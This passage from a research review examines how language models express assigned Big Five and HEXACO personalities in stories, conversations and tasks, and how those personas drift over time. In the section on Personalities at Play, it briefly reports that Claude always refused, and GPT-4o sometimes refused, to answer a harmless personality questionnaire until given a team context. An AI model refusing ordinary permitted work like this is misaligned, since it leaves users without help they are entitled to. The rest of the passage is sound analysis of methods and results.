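| Neuroticism | 1.83 | 5.17 | 1.63 |
| Openness | 2.90 | 6.30 | 2.61 |

These effect sizes are large partly because characters with the same assigned trait gave such similar answers. Llama 2's conscientious characters averaged 4.05 and its unconscientious ones 3.73, a difference of only 0.32 points, yet *d* is 1.16. Its "neurotic" characters averaged 2.70, on the calm side of the scale. A large *d* shows that the instruction had an effect, but characters told to be careless or anxious may still not score that way.

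The models often named traits despite being told not to. Words such as "introverted" and "neurotic" appeared in 96.56% of GPT-3.5's stories and 31.87% of GPT-4's. Jiang and colleagues therefore used only GPT-4's stories in the reading test and left out any that named a trait. Their filter didn't catch paraphrases. In one published story, the extravert's self-description "as an individual who thrives in the company of others" leaves the reader little to infer.

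### Word counts in models and people

To see whether the characters also wrote differently, Jiang and colleagues used LIWC to count 81 kinds of words. For each trait, they compared the 160 stories by characters assigned a high level of it with the 160 by characters assigned a low level. They did the same for 2,467 essays by people who had rated their own personalities.

| Trait | Examples found in both models and in people | GPT-3.5 overlap | GPT-4 overlap |
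|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | More positive words, more "we" and "help" | 16 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Agreeableness | More "we" and "help", fewer words about conflict | 16 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Conscientiousness | None of the examples listed | 1 of 31 | 11 of 31 |
| Neuroticism | More words about anxiety and mental health | 7 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Openness | More words about curiosity | 2 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

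The overlap columns count the links between a trait and a word category that appeared in both the human essays and the model's stories. Across all five traits, GPT-4 reproduced 66 of the 135 links found in the human essays, and GPT-3.5 reproduced 42. GPT-3.5 reproduced more links than GPT-4 for extraversion and agreeableness, but it named the narrator's traits in nearly all its stories, so it may have reproduced those links by describing the traits rather than by writing as a person with them would.

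The models also produced some links between personality and word choice that the human essays lack. Their conscientious characters wrote more about work and achievement, which fits the textbook description of the trait, but conscientious people in the essay collection did not. GPT-3.5's neurotic characters used fewer sad words than its stable ones, the opposite of the human pattern.

I would not read the overlap counts as a precise measure of how closely the models resemble people, because the people wrote stream-of-consciousness essays and the models wrote stories. The samples also differ in size, and at the usual 5% threshold a correlation of about 0.04 is significant among 2,467 essays but must reach about 0.11 among 320 stories. Some correlations in the human essays may therefore be too weak to detect in the stories, even if the models reproduced them exactly.

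### What readers could tell

For the reading test, Jiang and colleagues picked one GPT-4 story for each of the 32 profiles. Five online workers rated each narrator on all five traits from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as "high" and 1 or 2 as "low". A 3 counted as neutral, so it could never be correct. One group of readers did not know that an AI had written the stories, and another did. The table shows how often each group identified the assigned trait level, and how often GPT-4 did when it judged the stories.

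| Trait | One reader, unaware | Majority, unaware | One reader, told | Majority, told | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 68% | 84% | 60% | 72% | 97% |
| Agreeableness | 51% | 69% | 48% | 53% | 68% |
| Conscientiousness | 47% | 59% | 46% | 53% | 69% |
| Neuroticism | 41% | 59% | 39% | 41% | 56% |
| Openness | 46% | 53% | 40% | 41% | 59% |

Readers recognized extraversion clearly. The majority of unaware readers judged it correctly for 27 of the 32 stories, the basis for the "up to 80%" in Jiang and colleagues' abstract. Agreeableness was borderline, at 22 stories. The results for the other three traits are too weak to show that groups of readers can perceive all five, as Jiang and colleagues conclude. The best result among those three was 19 stories, and a reader tossing a coin for each story would get at least 19 right about one time in five.

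Individual readers scored 41 to 47%, above the 40% expected from picking one of the five ratings at random. Chance is 40% rather than 50% because the neutral rating always counts as an error.

The weaker traits did better in a second analysis. Unaware readers' ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at 0.64 for extraversion, 0.33 for agreeableness and 0.22 to 0.26 for the rest, all statistically significant. The significance tests seem to treat every rating as independent, although five readers rated each story, so they probably overstate the certainty.

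Readers also saw most narrators as conscientious. Half the characters were meant to be conscientious and half were not, so the average rating should have been about 3, but it was 3.86. One narrator who was meant to be unconscientious comes to a planning meeting with a confident plan to run the company retreat without a schedule. Only two of five readers recognised this as a lack of conscientiousness, which is understandable because the narrator did have a plan.

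### Readers who knew that an AI was the author

Readers were less accurate on every trait when they knew where the stories came from. For individual readers, accuracy fell by only 1 to 8 percentage points, and chance could explain the drop on any one trait. The correlation with questionnaire scores gives better evidence of a decline for extraversion, where it fell from 0.64 to 0.42. For agreeableness it barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32.

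Part of the cause may be that informed readers noticed much the same things about a narrator as other readers did but hesitated to attribute a strong personality to a machine. Their ratings varied less on four of the five traits. For agreeableness, the standard deviation fell from 1.15 to 0.84. Ratings closer to the middle include more 3s, which the scoring always counts as mistakes.

Informed readers may also have been rating the AI itself. On average, they found the narrators slightly more agreeable and more open than unaware readers did, as they might if they were picturing a polite, knowledgeable chatbot. They also found the stories less personal (3.99 out of 5, compared with 4.32), though ratings of readability, coherence and believability barely changed. Their comments were kinder, and some praised the AI's skill. Unaware readers speculated about the author instead, and one remarked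 that "the writer seems like he is not really fun to be around". *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) similarly reports that users' evaluations of language models depended more on their expectations than on the models' performance.

Labelling some human stories as AI-written would help separate these explanations. If readers then became worse at judging the human writers, the label alone would be responsible. Jiang and colleagues included no human stories in their reading test. The lower figures are more relevant to chatbots used as companions or tutors, because their users normally know they are talking to software.

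### Life stories from 290 real profiles

Few people are as extreme as an "introverted, antagonistic, conscientious" character, and most are nearer the middle on most traits. Wigler and colleagues started from real people instead, using data from 290 volunteers who had answered the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and further scales on trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits. The volunteers had also held short recorded conversations with each other.

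Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a prompt of about 1,000 words, beginning "You are someone who". The prompt described the person's temperament in ordinary language, with examples of behaviour, and included some facts from their conversations and a brief description of their appearance. GPT-4.1 then played this person in a 24-question life-story interview, adapted from one that psychologists use. The questions covered topics such as an early memory, a challenge and plans for the future, and the answers formed a narrative of roughly 8,000 words. A judge model that was given neither the prompt nor the original answers then used the narrative to fill in the HEXACO questionnaire for its narrator.

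With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the recovered scores correlated with the volunteers' own at 0.750 on average, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. With that average correlation, the recovered scores would rank two random volunteers correctly on a trait about 77% of the time. When Sonnet scored the 1,000-word prompts directly, the correlation was 0.882, so the stories kept most, but not all, of the personality information in the prompts.

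Wigler and colleagues compare their 0.750 with the median of 0.887 for people who take a HEXACO questionnaire twice, and describe it as 85% of the human ceiling. This comparison is a bit misleading because someone who takes a test twice may be in a different mood the second time or read an item differently, whereas the prompt writer had all 60 answers from the same sitting that the judge was trying to reconstruct. The 0.882 from the prompt is a better benchmark because it measures how much the judge could recover before anyone wrote a story.

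The result held across all ten models that wrote stories, with average recovery ranging from 0.638 for Hermes 4 405B to about 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest averages, 0.649, although it was the best judge. Wigler and colleagues suspect that its training as an assistant makes the personalities it writes less pronounced without harming its ability to recognize them. The nine additional scales could also be partly recovered from GPT-4.1's stories, with correlations from 0.314 to 0.645.

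Assigned personality showed in the content of the 290 characters' stories but hardly at all in their form. Emotional people's narrators were more vulnerable (a correlation of 0.744), and agreeable people's were warmer (0.584). When asked about a life challenge, narrators high in emotionality tended to write from inside the struggle, with phrases like "a knot in my chest", while calmer ones looked back on a problem they had solved. Sentence length and paragraph structure were nearly unrelated to personality, and average sentence length varied far less between narrators than between the same people in conversation.

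### The personality a model starts from

Correlations don't measure the level of the scores, so the correlation could be perfect even if the stories made everyone sound a point more honest than they are. Wigler and colleagues therefore traced where the average scores shifted, starting with how models behave without an assigned personality.

| Questionnaire answers without a persona | Honesty-humility | Emotionality | Conscientiousness |
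|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Average person | 3.43 | 3.29 | 3.69 |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, so these models describe themselves as almost perfectly honest, diligent and unemotional. A habit of agreeing with everything can't produce scores at both ends of the scale. But the models were given all 60 statements at once, and Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when given many items together. The default scores were less extreme in life stories written without a persona, with honesty-humility between 4.4 and 4.8 and emotionality 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than in the questionnaires.

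The decomposition splits the shift in average scores into three parts:

$$\text{total bias} = \text{prompt bias} + \text{default bias} + \text{effect of the persona}$$

Prompt bias arises when Opus turns the answers into a description. Default bias is the pull of the personality that appears without any persona. The effect of the persona is what remains, and it is negative when the persona pulls the story back from too high a default. For honesty-humility, with GPT-4.1 writing and Sonnet judging, the published figures give

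$$0.499 + 1.780 - 1.409 = 0.870$$

The persona removed most of the default bias, but GPT-4.1's narrators were still almost a point too honest. More than half of the remaining error came from the prompt, which made people sound more honest than they said they were.

The 1.780 seems too large for a baseline based on stories, because GPT-4.1's stories without a persona scored 4.4 on honesty-humility, only about one point above the average person. It fits the questionnaire default of 5.0 better. If the baseline did come from the questionnaire, the persona had a smaller default tendency to overcome in the stories than the decomposition suggests, though the total error would be the same.

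Two judges showed almost the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.994), which Wigler and colleagues attribute to training the models share. A simpler possibility is that the bias was in the stories, which were the same for both judges. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models rewrote human writing, the new versions suggested an author who was somewhat more agreeable and open than the real one, and clearly less extraverted (*d* = 0.52).

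Unflattering traits were also the hardest to put into the prompts. On the 15 profiles furthest from the models' defaults, several models could describe the person fairly accurately, but only Opus consistently did so without softening the unpleasant parts. To check whether safety training was the cause, the researchers tried a version of Gemma 3 27B with that training removed. Recovery fell from 0.714 to 0.647, and for honesty-humility from 0.414 to 0.117. They conclude that the model was unable to write such people, rather than refusing to. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model, and removing safety training can damage a model in other ways.

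### The same people in conversation

Wigler and colleagues used the recordings to test whether a character behaves like the person it is based on. Three models rated ten features, such as warmth, dominance and vulnerability, in the life stories and in the real conversations of 248 volunteers. The correlation between story and conversation averaged 0.184, ranging from 0.084 for humour to 0.268 for vulnerability.

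This link is weak. By the arithmetic used for Park and colleagues' results, of two people, the one with the warmer or more dominant narrator would be the warmer or more dominant speaker about 56 times in 100. Wigler and colleagues report that nine of the ten features were significant, but only five meet the 0.005 threshold they set to allow for running ten tests. The other four have p-values between 0.008 and 0.039.

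A faithful portrayal might not do much better, since the conversations lasted about three minutes and the speakers had a task to complete. Personality scores estimated from the volunteers' conversations correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.046 to 0.418, depending on the trait. The three raters also agreed less about conversations than about stories.

On the other hand, the 0.184 could overstate how well the model captured personality, because the prompts contained biographical facts taken from these conversations. If a volunteer mentioned a difficult illness, that fact could make both the conversation and the story sound vulnerable, even if the model had captured nothing about temperament. Rerunning the comparison without the facts would show how much of the 0.184 depends on them.

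The results for emotionality are harder to explain this way. Volunteers high in emotionality had narrators whose mood changed more from one part of the interview to the next (0.303), and the volunteers' own mood varied more between conversation partners (0.170). No single fact would obviously produce both patterns, although a prompt describing someone as emotional may well produce the first by itself.

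### Does the story only restate the prompt?

A 1,000-word description of a person contains most of what a judge needs, so a model could pass the test by repeating it. Wigler and colleagues checked for near-verbatim copying by comparing every sentence in the stories, about 2.3 million words, with the questionnaire's items. No sentence came close to reproducing one, but each story contained an average of 7.9 self-descriptions that made the same point as an item in different words. The check also did not test for copying from the prompt, which is more likely than copying from a questionnaire that GPT-4.1 had never been shown.

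In another test, judge models read a story and chose which of five personality descriptions it was written from, with all biographical details removed from the descriptions. Two judges were right 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95% of the time, but it had also written the stripped descriptions and may have recognised its own wording. Removing the biographical details meant the judges couldn't rely only on facts such as a person's job. However, the stories could still have repeated their prompts, which would have made them the easiest to match because the stripped descriptions came from those prompts. The four wrong descriptions were also chosen at random, so many of them probably described very different people.

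The best evidence that the stories do more than repeat their prompts comes from comparing the content of the two. Of 90 pairings of a content feature with a trait, 54 showed a stronger link in the story than in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had therefore worked the traits into the events and feelings it invented, though it may also have exaggerated them.

Restatement is also a problem with short prompts. Molchanova and colleagues asked human annotators to highlight the words that revealed a trait, and 16% of the language patterns came from the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes stated its assigned traits despite an instruction not to, and the researchers had to remove these statements before anyone judged the texts.

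### Models judging models

No human reader scored the narrators in the life-story study. In the main test, the judge and writer models came from different companies, so the judge could not be recognising its own style, but these companies train their models on much of the same text. If the models have all learned to associate agreeableness with baking cookies for neighbours, the writer can include that detail and the judge can rate the narrator as agreeable, whether or not a human reader would.

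PersonaLLM shows that the concern is justified, because GPT-4's ratings of its own stories are a poor guide to what people will think of them. GPT-4 recognised extraversion in 31 of 32 of its own stories, while an individual human reader was right about two-thirds of the time. It also gave the stories between 4.84 and 5.00 for every quality from readability to likeability, including a perfect 5.00 for how personal they felt, while human averages were between 3.62 and 4.38.

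In other comparisons, agreement between model judges and people ranges from excellent to very poor. In *PERSONA* (2026), two judge models rated 200 responses for particular traits, and their ratings correlated at more than 0.87 with the consensus of three experts. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one author rated 50 items on the Big Five. The judge gave the same rating 62% of the time and was within one point 88% of the time. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between judge and human ratings of single texts was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. It improved when the researchers averaged ratings over many texts by the same model.

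Much of this variation probably comes from how obvious the trait is. If researchers steer a model strongly towards a trait, some responses will express it strongly and others not at all, and any competent judge will rank them correctly. Subtler differences leave more room for disagreement, so high agreement in a study with exaggerated traits doesn't show that the same judge can be trusted with a mildly introverted character. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a judge's scores as the personality that a reader might perceive, a weaker claim that avoids part of this problem.

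Classifiers trained on human writing don't solve the problem either. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) found that emotion classifiers trained on human texts failed on texts by language models, and vice versa. Emotion and personality differ, but classifiers for either rely on people and models expressing it in similar words.

### Exaggerated characters

PersonaLLM's published stories illustrate how models make a trait visible. The introvert sits at home with books, music and art until a neighbour, Mrs. Jenkins, telephones. The narrator who is closed to experience also sits at home with a book, until a neighbour, again called Mrs. Jenkins, brings cookies. Four of the ten published excerpts describe a quiet place as the narrator's "sanctuary". Such obvious cues help explain why readers could spot the introverts.

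*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 stories by people with 4,400 by eight models, using the same story ideas and no assigned personality. The models' protagonists were more often stylised, meaning exaggerated or built from conventional patterns. Most of the models were small, and the strongest were GPT-4o mini and Llama 70B, so current models may write better characters. A judge model did the classifying here too, after the researchers had checked its labels against human ones on 100 stories.

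The word counts in PersonaLLM also suggest exaggeration. Among GPT-4's characters, openness scores correlated at 0.55 with the use of words about curiosity. The correlation is this high partly because the characters were all either very open or very closed. If the gap between the two groups is equivalent to four standard deviations among people, the same link would produce a correlation of about 0.3 in an ordinary population. That is still high for one category of words, given that Park and colleagues needed 5,106 features to reach 0.43 for openness in people.

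Researchers can measure caricature more directly with CoMPosT, which *Shachi* (2025) describes and reproduces with GPT-3.5. One score measures whether a persona's text can be told apart from the model's default text, and a second measures how much the text amplifies features associated with the persona and the topic. A good simulation scores high on the first and low on the second, but a reader who only has to guess the trait will reward high scores on both. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) traces unrealistically partisan users in simulated social networks to particular political details in their personas. Adding detail doesn't reliably help, since Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions can make personas less distinct from one another.

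Personality is harder to judge from real people's writing than from a model's. When *LEX-EC* (2026) tested model judges on human essays, the judges picked up statistical traces of many traits but couldn't reliably classify individual authors. The closest human comparison that Wigler and colleagues cite for life stories is a program trained on real people's narratives, whose scores correlated with the narrators' own at about 0.40, compared with 0.750 for their model-written stories. People's lives contain a great deal that has nothing to do with their personality, while a model working from a personality description has little else to write about. Similarly, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* that when GPT-4 answered questionnaires in the role of real people, its answers were more internally consistent than those people's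 own.

The life stories are probably less exaggerated than those in PersonaLLM, because they were based on real people's profiles. The recovered scores had standard deviations of roughly 0.55 to 0.75, no wider than the spread Huang and colleagues report for people on the BFI, so the judges did not find the characters unusually extreme as a group. But the volunteers never wrote life stories of their own, so we can't tell whether a character with a volunteer's profile tells a story such a person might tell, or one in which every episode illustrates the profile.

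## Expression in conversation and across roles and tasks

A persona that is clear in a story can become less clear in a conversation. A model writing a story in character produces all the text and decides what happens. In a conversation, someone else supplies half the text, and the character may also have a task, such as selling a microwave oven.

### Reading a partner's story

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, did an early test of two opposite characters, both played by GPT-3.5. The "creative" character was extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" one was the opposite on every trait. Each agent answered the BFI-44 questionnaire, wrote an 800-word personal story as in PersonaLLM, and then answered the questionnaire again. In a second version, each agent saw a story by an agent of the other type before writing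 its own.

The creative agents' scores hardly changed in either version, but the analytical agents' scores changed a lot on three traits. The table shows their published totals converted to the usual 1-to-5 scale.

| Trait | Before writing | After writing alone | After reading a creative agent's story and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
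| Openness | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The analytical agents came to resemble the creative ones, but more so when they had no partner, so the partner can't be the cause. More likely, writing a story shifted GPT-3.5 back towards its default profile, which is fairly agreeable, conscientious and open. The creative character was close to that default from the start, so it had little room to shift. Neuroticism was its one trait that didn't fit the default, and the creative agents never really showed it, averaging 2.0.

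The agents' writing did change after they read a partner's story. A simple classifier using LIWC word counts could tell the two characters apart 98.5% of the time when they wrote alone, but only 66% of the time after each had read the other's story. Guessing would get 50%. Here the creative agents changed more than the analytical ones, and began to use more words for sadness and other negative emotions. Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical agents adapted less because their prompt made them closed to experience.

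Imitation is a simpler explanation for the change in language. The prompt introduced the partner's story only with the words "Last response to question is", so GPT-3.5 may have treated it as an example to follow. Some correlations between personality and word choice changed sign. Extraversion scores correlated with words for positive emotion at 0.70 in the stories written alone, and at −0.23 in those written after reading a partner's. Reading one story is also a very limited form of interaction, as Frisch and Giulianelli acknowledge.

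### An AI teammate's questionnaire, messages and memories

Samadi and Nixon (2026), in *Personalities at Play*, compared models' self-reports with how an agent talks in a team and what it writes afterwards. They first gave the BFI-44 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3, with each model playing all 32 combinations of high and low traits.

The four models produced sharply different profiles when prompted to, averaging 4.74 on traits the prompt set to high and 1.71 on traits it set to low. With a one-sentence prompt, the gap between high and low ranged from 2.71 points for Grok-3 to 3.67 for Gemini, out of a possible 4. Adding trait definitions or lists of the traits' narrower components made no significant difference, presumably because the models could already interpret the trait names.

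Without a persona or any context, Claude refused to fill in the form every time and GPT-4o refused 40% of the time. Both always complied once the prompt said they were working in a team. Default profiles in this team setting differed considerably between models. Gemini scored 4.98 on conscientiousness and 1.10 on neuroticism, while GPT-4o scored 4.07 and 2.75.

In the second half of the study, Samadi and Nixon added an AI participant to 20 group discussions that psychology students had held in 2011. The agent read each transcript message by message and decided whether to say something. Its prompt set one trait to high and the other four to medium. After every 20 messages, it wrote a long-term memory with a summary, insights and a personal reflection, and it could consult the latest memory before speaking again.

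The table compares one revealing word category for each trait. Cohen's *d* measures the difference between the agent with that trait and the other four agents.

| Assigned trait | Words about | *d* in messages | *d* in memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Positive emotion | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Agreeableness | Helping others | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Conscientiousness | Achievement | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | 0.02 | 1.87 |
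| Openness | Insight | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Extraversion was the clearest trait in the messages. The extraverted agent also used "we" and "you" more often, though all these differences were tiny. Agreeableness and neuroticism had no significant effect on the messages. The extraverted agent spoke 48% more often than the neurotic one, but the program used "personality-specific thresholds" to decide whether an agent spoke, so the researchers may have built in this difference.

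The memories expressed personality more strongly, apart from openness, which had no significant effect there. Message length explains some of the contrast. In a 27-word message, one extra word changes a percentage by almost four points, and this random variation makes *d* small. The raw averages avoid this problem, and the effect of neuroticism is still much larger in the memories. Anxiety words made up 0.18% of the neurotic agent's messages, against 0.16% for the other agents, but 1.95% of its memories, against 0.19%. The contrast is milder for extraversion. The extraverted agent used positive words 42% more often than the other agents in messages and 76% more often in memories.

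Samadi and Nixon conclude that memory amplifies personality. But the instructions for the memory called for a "subjective interpretation of the interaction from the AI's personality", whereas in the discussion the agent had to talk about assigned readings. The agent may simply have expressed its persona where the prompt called for it. It also had its anxious memories available when it spoke, but its messages sounded no more anxious than anyone else's.

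The study is weaker evidence of a gap between questionnaires and conversation than it appears. GPT-4o mini, which played the teammate, was not one of the four models that answered the questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues had already found it less responsive than GPT-4o to instructions about openness. The questionnaire half of the study compared high trait levels with low ones, while the discussion half compared high with medium. The students' messages had been fixed since 2011, so nobody replied to the agent.

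### The effects of role and style

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and varied the situation along with the trait. They gave the model either no persona or a list of adjectives describing a high level of one trait, such as "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying". The model played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. In some dialogues, they also instructed it to be as emotional or as rational as possible. They generated 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for every combination, 2,160 in all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the character's Big Five traits in each.

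The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each factor accounted for. Their measure, omega squared, is 0 if a factor makes no difference and 1 if it explains everything. These are the results for English:

| Trait rated | Trait in the prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
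| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

An instruction about style had several times more effect on how conscientious or agreeable a character seemed than an instruction to have the trait. Rational characters seemed conscientious and emotional ones seemed agreeable, whether or not the prompt mentioned either trait. Openness depended heavily on the role, because a chat leaves more room for curiosity than buying a microwave does. The personas also became hard to tell apart in the salesperson's role, except for the neurotic one.

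These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They compared opposite extremes of style, but for the trait they compared only a high level with an unspecified one. A model with no persona already tends to be agreeable and conscientious, so telling it to be kind changes little. Comparing kind characters with hostile ones would almost certainly have given agreeableness a much larger share.

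The results may also depend on which model judges the dialogues. When o3-mini rated the English dialogues again, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. No human rated any of these dialogues. The English and Japanese results were similar overall, though an emotional chat partner without a persona came across as more neurotic in English.

Neuroticism barely showed in Samadi and Nixon's team discussions, but in the ordinary chats here every character with the anxious persona received the maximum score for it. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, six blunt adjectives are a stronger instruction than "high neuroticism", and judging a whole dialogue can reveal more than counting words in one short message. So the weak signal in the team discussions isn't a general limit on what models can express in conversation. It is less clear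 whether anyone would want a character this anxious, since the scores were always at the maximum and showed no gradations.

### Which personas carry over between tasks

A developer may also want a persona to stay consistent across different kinds of writing. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested this with five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The personas specified a mood (happy or sad), an occupation, a Big Five profile or a political position. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to open questions, such as one about its taste in music, with and without a follow-up exchange. GPT-4o labelled the free text, for example as introverted or extraverted.

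Their measure of consistency is entropy, which describes how evenly the labels are spread:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log n}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of responses with label $x$, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. The entropy is 0 if a persona comes across as introverted in all ten of its responses, 0.47 if it does so in nine, and 1 if the responses are evenly split. The researchers counted a response with no clear sign of either label as split between the two. The table gives the average entropy on the characteristic that the prompt assigned, so lower numbers mean greater consistency.

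| Persona | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Personality | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Political position | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The models expressed mood most consistently and political position least consistently. A sad character can sound sad about anything, but a libertarian has little reason to mention the state when asked about music. Some of the inconsistency measured by entropy is therefore just a lack of opportunity to express the assigned persona. Among the personality traits, the models had the most trouble with low conscientiousness and low agreeableness, which matches the results from questionnaires.

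A model can also score well on entropy by consistently ignoring its instructions. All three models in the table expressed a more consistent personality when the prompt assigned only an occupation than when it assigned a personality. For Llama 3.3 70B, the entropy of the personality labels was 0.16 with an occupation and 0.27 with a personality profile. Without an assigned personality, the models reliably sounded cheerful, conscientious and agreeable, and profiles that specified other traits made them less consistent. Reusens and colleagues therefore also report which label each persona received, and some of these results are stereotypes. Every occupation except the economist came across as extraverted, and sad characters seemed less conscientious and less open than happy ones.

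Surveys, essays and posts gave the most consistent results. In replies to open questions, the assigned characteristics were not significantly more consistent than those the prompt didn't specify. A follow-up exchange helped slightly, probably because GPT-4o had more text to judge. But the character replied only twice, so these conversations were too short for the persona to fade.

### Persona drift

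Personas often weaken in longer conversations. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o debated topics such as nuclear energy with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B or a DeepSeek model. Each debater had a random combination of high and low traits and had to keep its turns under 50 words. Judge models then guessed the traits. According to *Personalities at Play*, the study found that models show their assigned traits at first, then quickly revert to high openness, high conscientiousness, low extraversion and low neuroticism.

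The first published version of the study has stronger evidence that models have default traits than that they revert to them during a debate. Three of the judges recognised high agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness more than 90% of the time, but they did much worse with low levels of these traits and rarely detected high extraversion or neuroticism. The judges rated each debate as a whole, so these figures don't show whether a persona faded or never appeared. The judges may also have been inclined to rate any debater as open and conscientious, because anyone who argues carefully about nuclear energy looks that way. They agreed with each other least about extraversion, where agreement beyond chance was between 0.10 and 0.29, with 1 being perfect.

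Measuring drift requires testing the model repeatedly. *SPASM* (2026) describes a method that asks the model the same questions about the character's worries, feelings and motives at fixed points in the conversation. A program turns each answer into a vector and calculates its distance from the original answer. This takes little effort, but it tests only what the character says when asked. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which such direct answers stayed in character while the character's spontaneous behaviour faded, so these questions may miss the drift that users notice.

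Estimates of how quickly models drift vary. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and others that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. In the 36-turn conversations of *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), larger models drifted more than smaller ones, and assigning a persona did not ensure a stable identity. In PERSIST, by contrast, large models became steadier when they saw their earlier answers, but a questionnaire repeatedly brings up the character's personality, which an open conversation may not do.

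The best recent measurements come from Leins and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Some ADHD symptoms, such as distractibility and carelessness, also appear in questionnaires as signs of low conscientiousness, one of the Big Five traits. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 per speaker. After every four turns, four judge models that had not seen the persona rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

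With nothing to stop the drift, strong models from 2026 lost most of an assigned character within a conversation of ordinary length. Their average score fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four. The decline was fastest at the start, with about 8 of the 20 points lost between the first rating and the second, when the student had spoken only four times.

A model may also drift when nobody has given it a character. *The Assistant Axis* found that the internal activity of three open models moved away from the default assistant most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and hardly at all in conversations about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding when it tested 23 models as agents in much longer sessions. Some models drifted almost at once, and one barely changed. Replacing the history with a summary, as coding tools do when a session gets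 too long, did not reliably restore the assistant's manner. However, the models were continuing sessions recorded with other models, so they may drift less in their own.

### Slowing the drift

Leins and colleagues also compared five ways to keep the student in character. Each added a message to the model's context for its next reply only. The message was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, the complete persona again, or a new instruction that another model wrote based on which symptoms had faded. They added the reminder and the full persona either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the symptom score had moved more than about 4 points from its starting level.

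| Message | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | When drift appears | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift appears | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about particular symptoms | When drift appears | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending messages only after drift appeared had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, partly because scores drifted so much that the messages went out at nearly every opportunity. The content of the messages mattered more than their timing. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, and instructions about particular symptoms worked much better than either. Even with those instructions, scores fell by nearly 8 points, because the 87% doesn't cover the steep decline before the first message.

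The effect of a reminder or a repeated persona was also brief. With the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly steady in the four turns after a message, then fell by about 5 points in the next four.

The evidence that the specific instructions work is partly circular. The model that wrote them had access to the judges' ratings for all 18 symptoms, and the same judges then rated the same symptoms to measure the result. A student told to lose track of the question will score higher for distractibility, but a human friend might find the performance forced. Ratings on a different scale, or by people, would be a fairer test.

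One common explanation for drift is that the persona makes up a shrinking share of the text the model reads, so it influences each new word less. This fits the advantage of repeating the full persona. Another explanation is that training rewards agreeable and helpful replies, which pulls the model away from any character who is neither. This fits the results of several experiments in which the drift was towards the default profile. Both explanations could be true, and Leins and colleagues did not test between them.

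### Inconsistency or adaptation

Researchers disagree about whether a character that changes with the situation is a failure. Reusens and colleagues treat the differences between tasks as inconsistency and advise caution in using such personas for realistic conversations. Bhandari and colleagues also see the variation in their debates as a sign that models struggle to maintain a personality.

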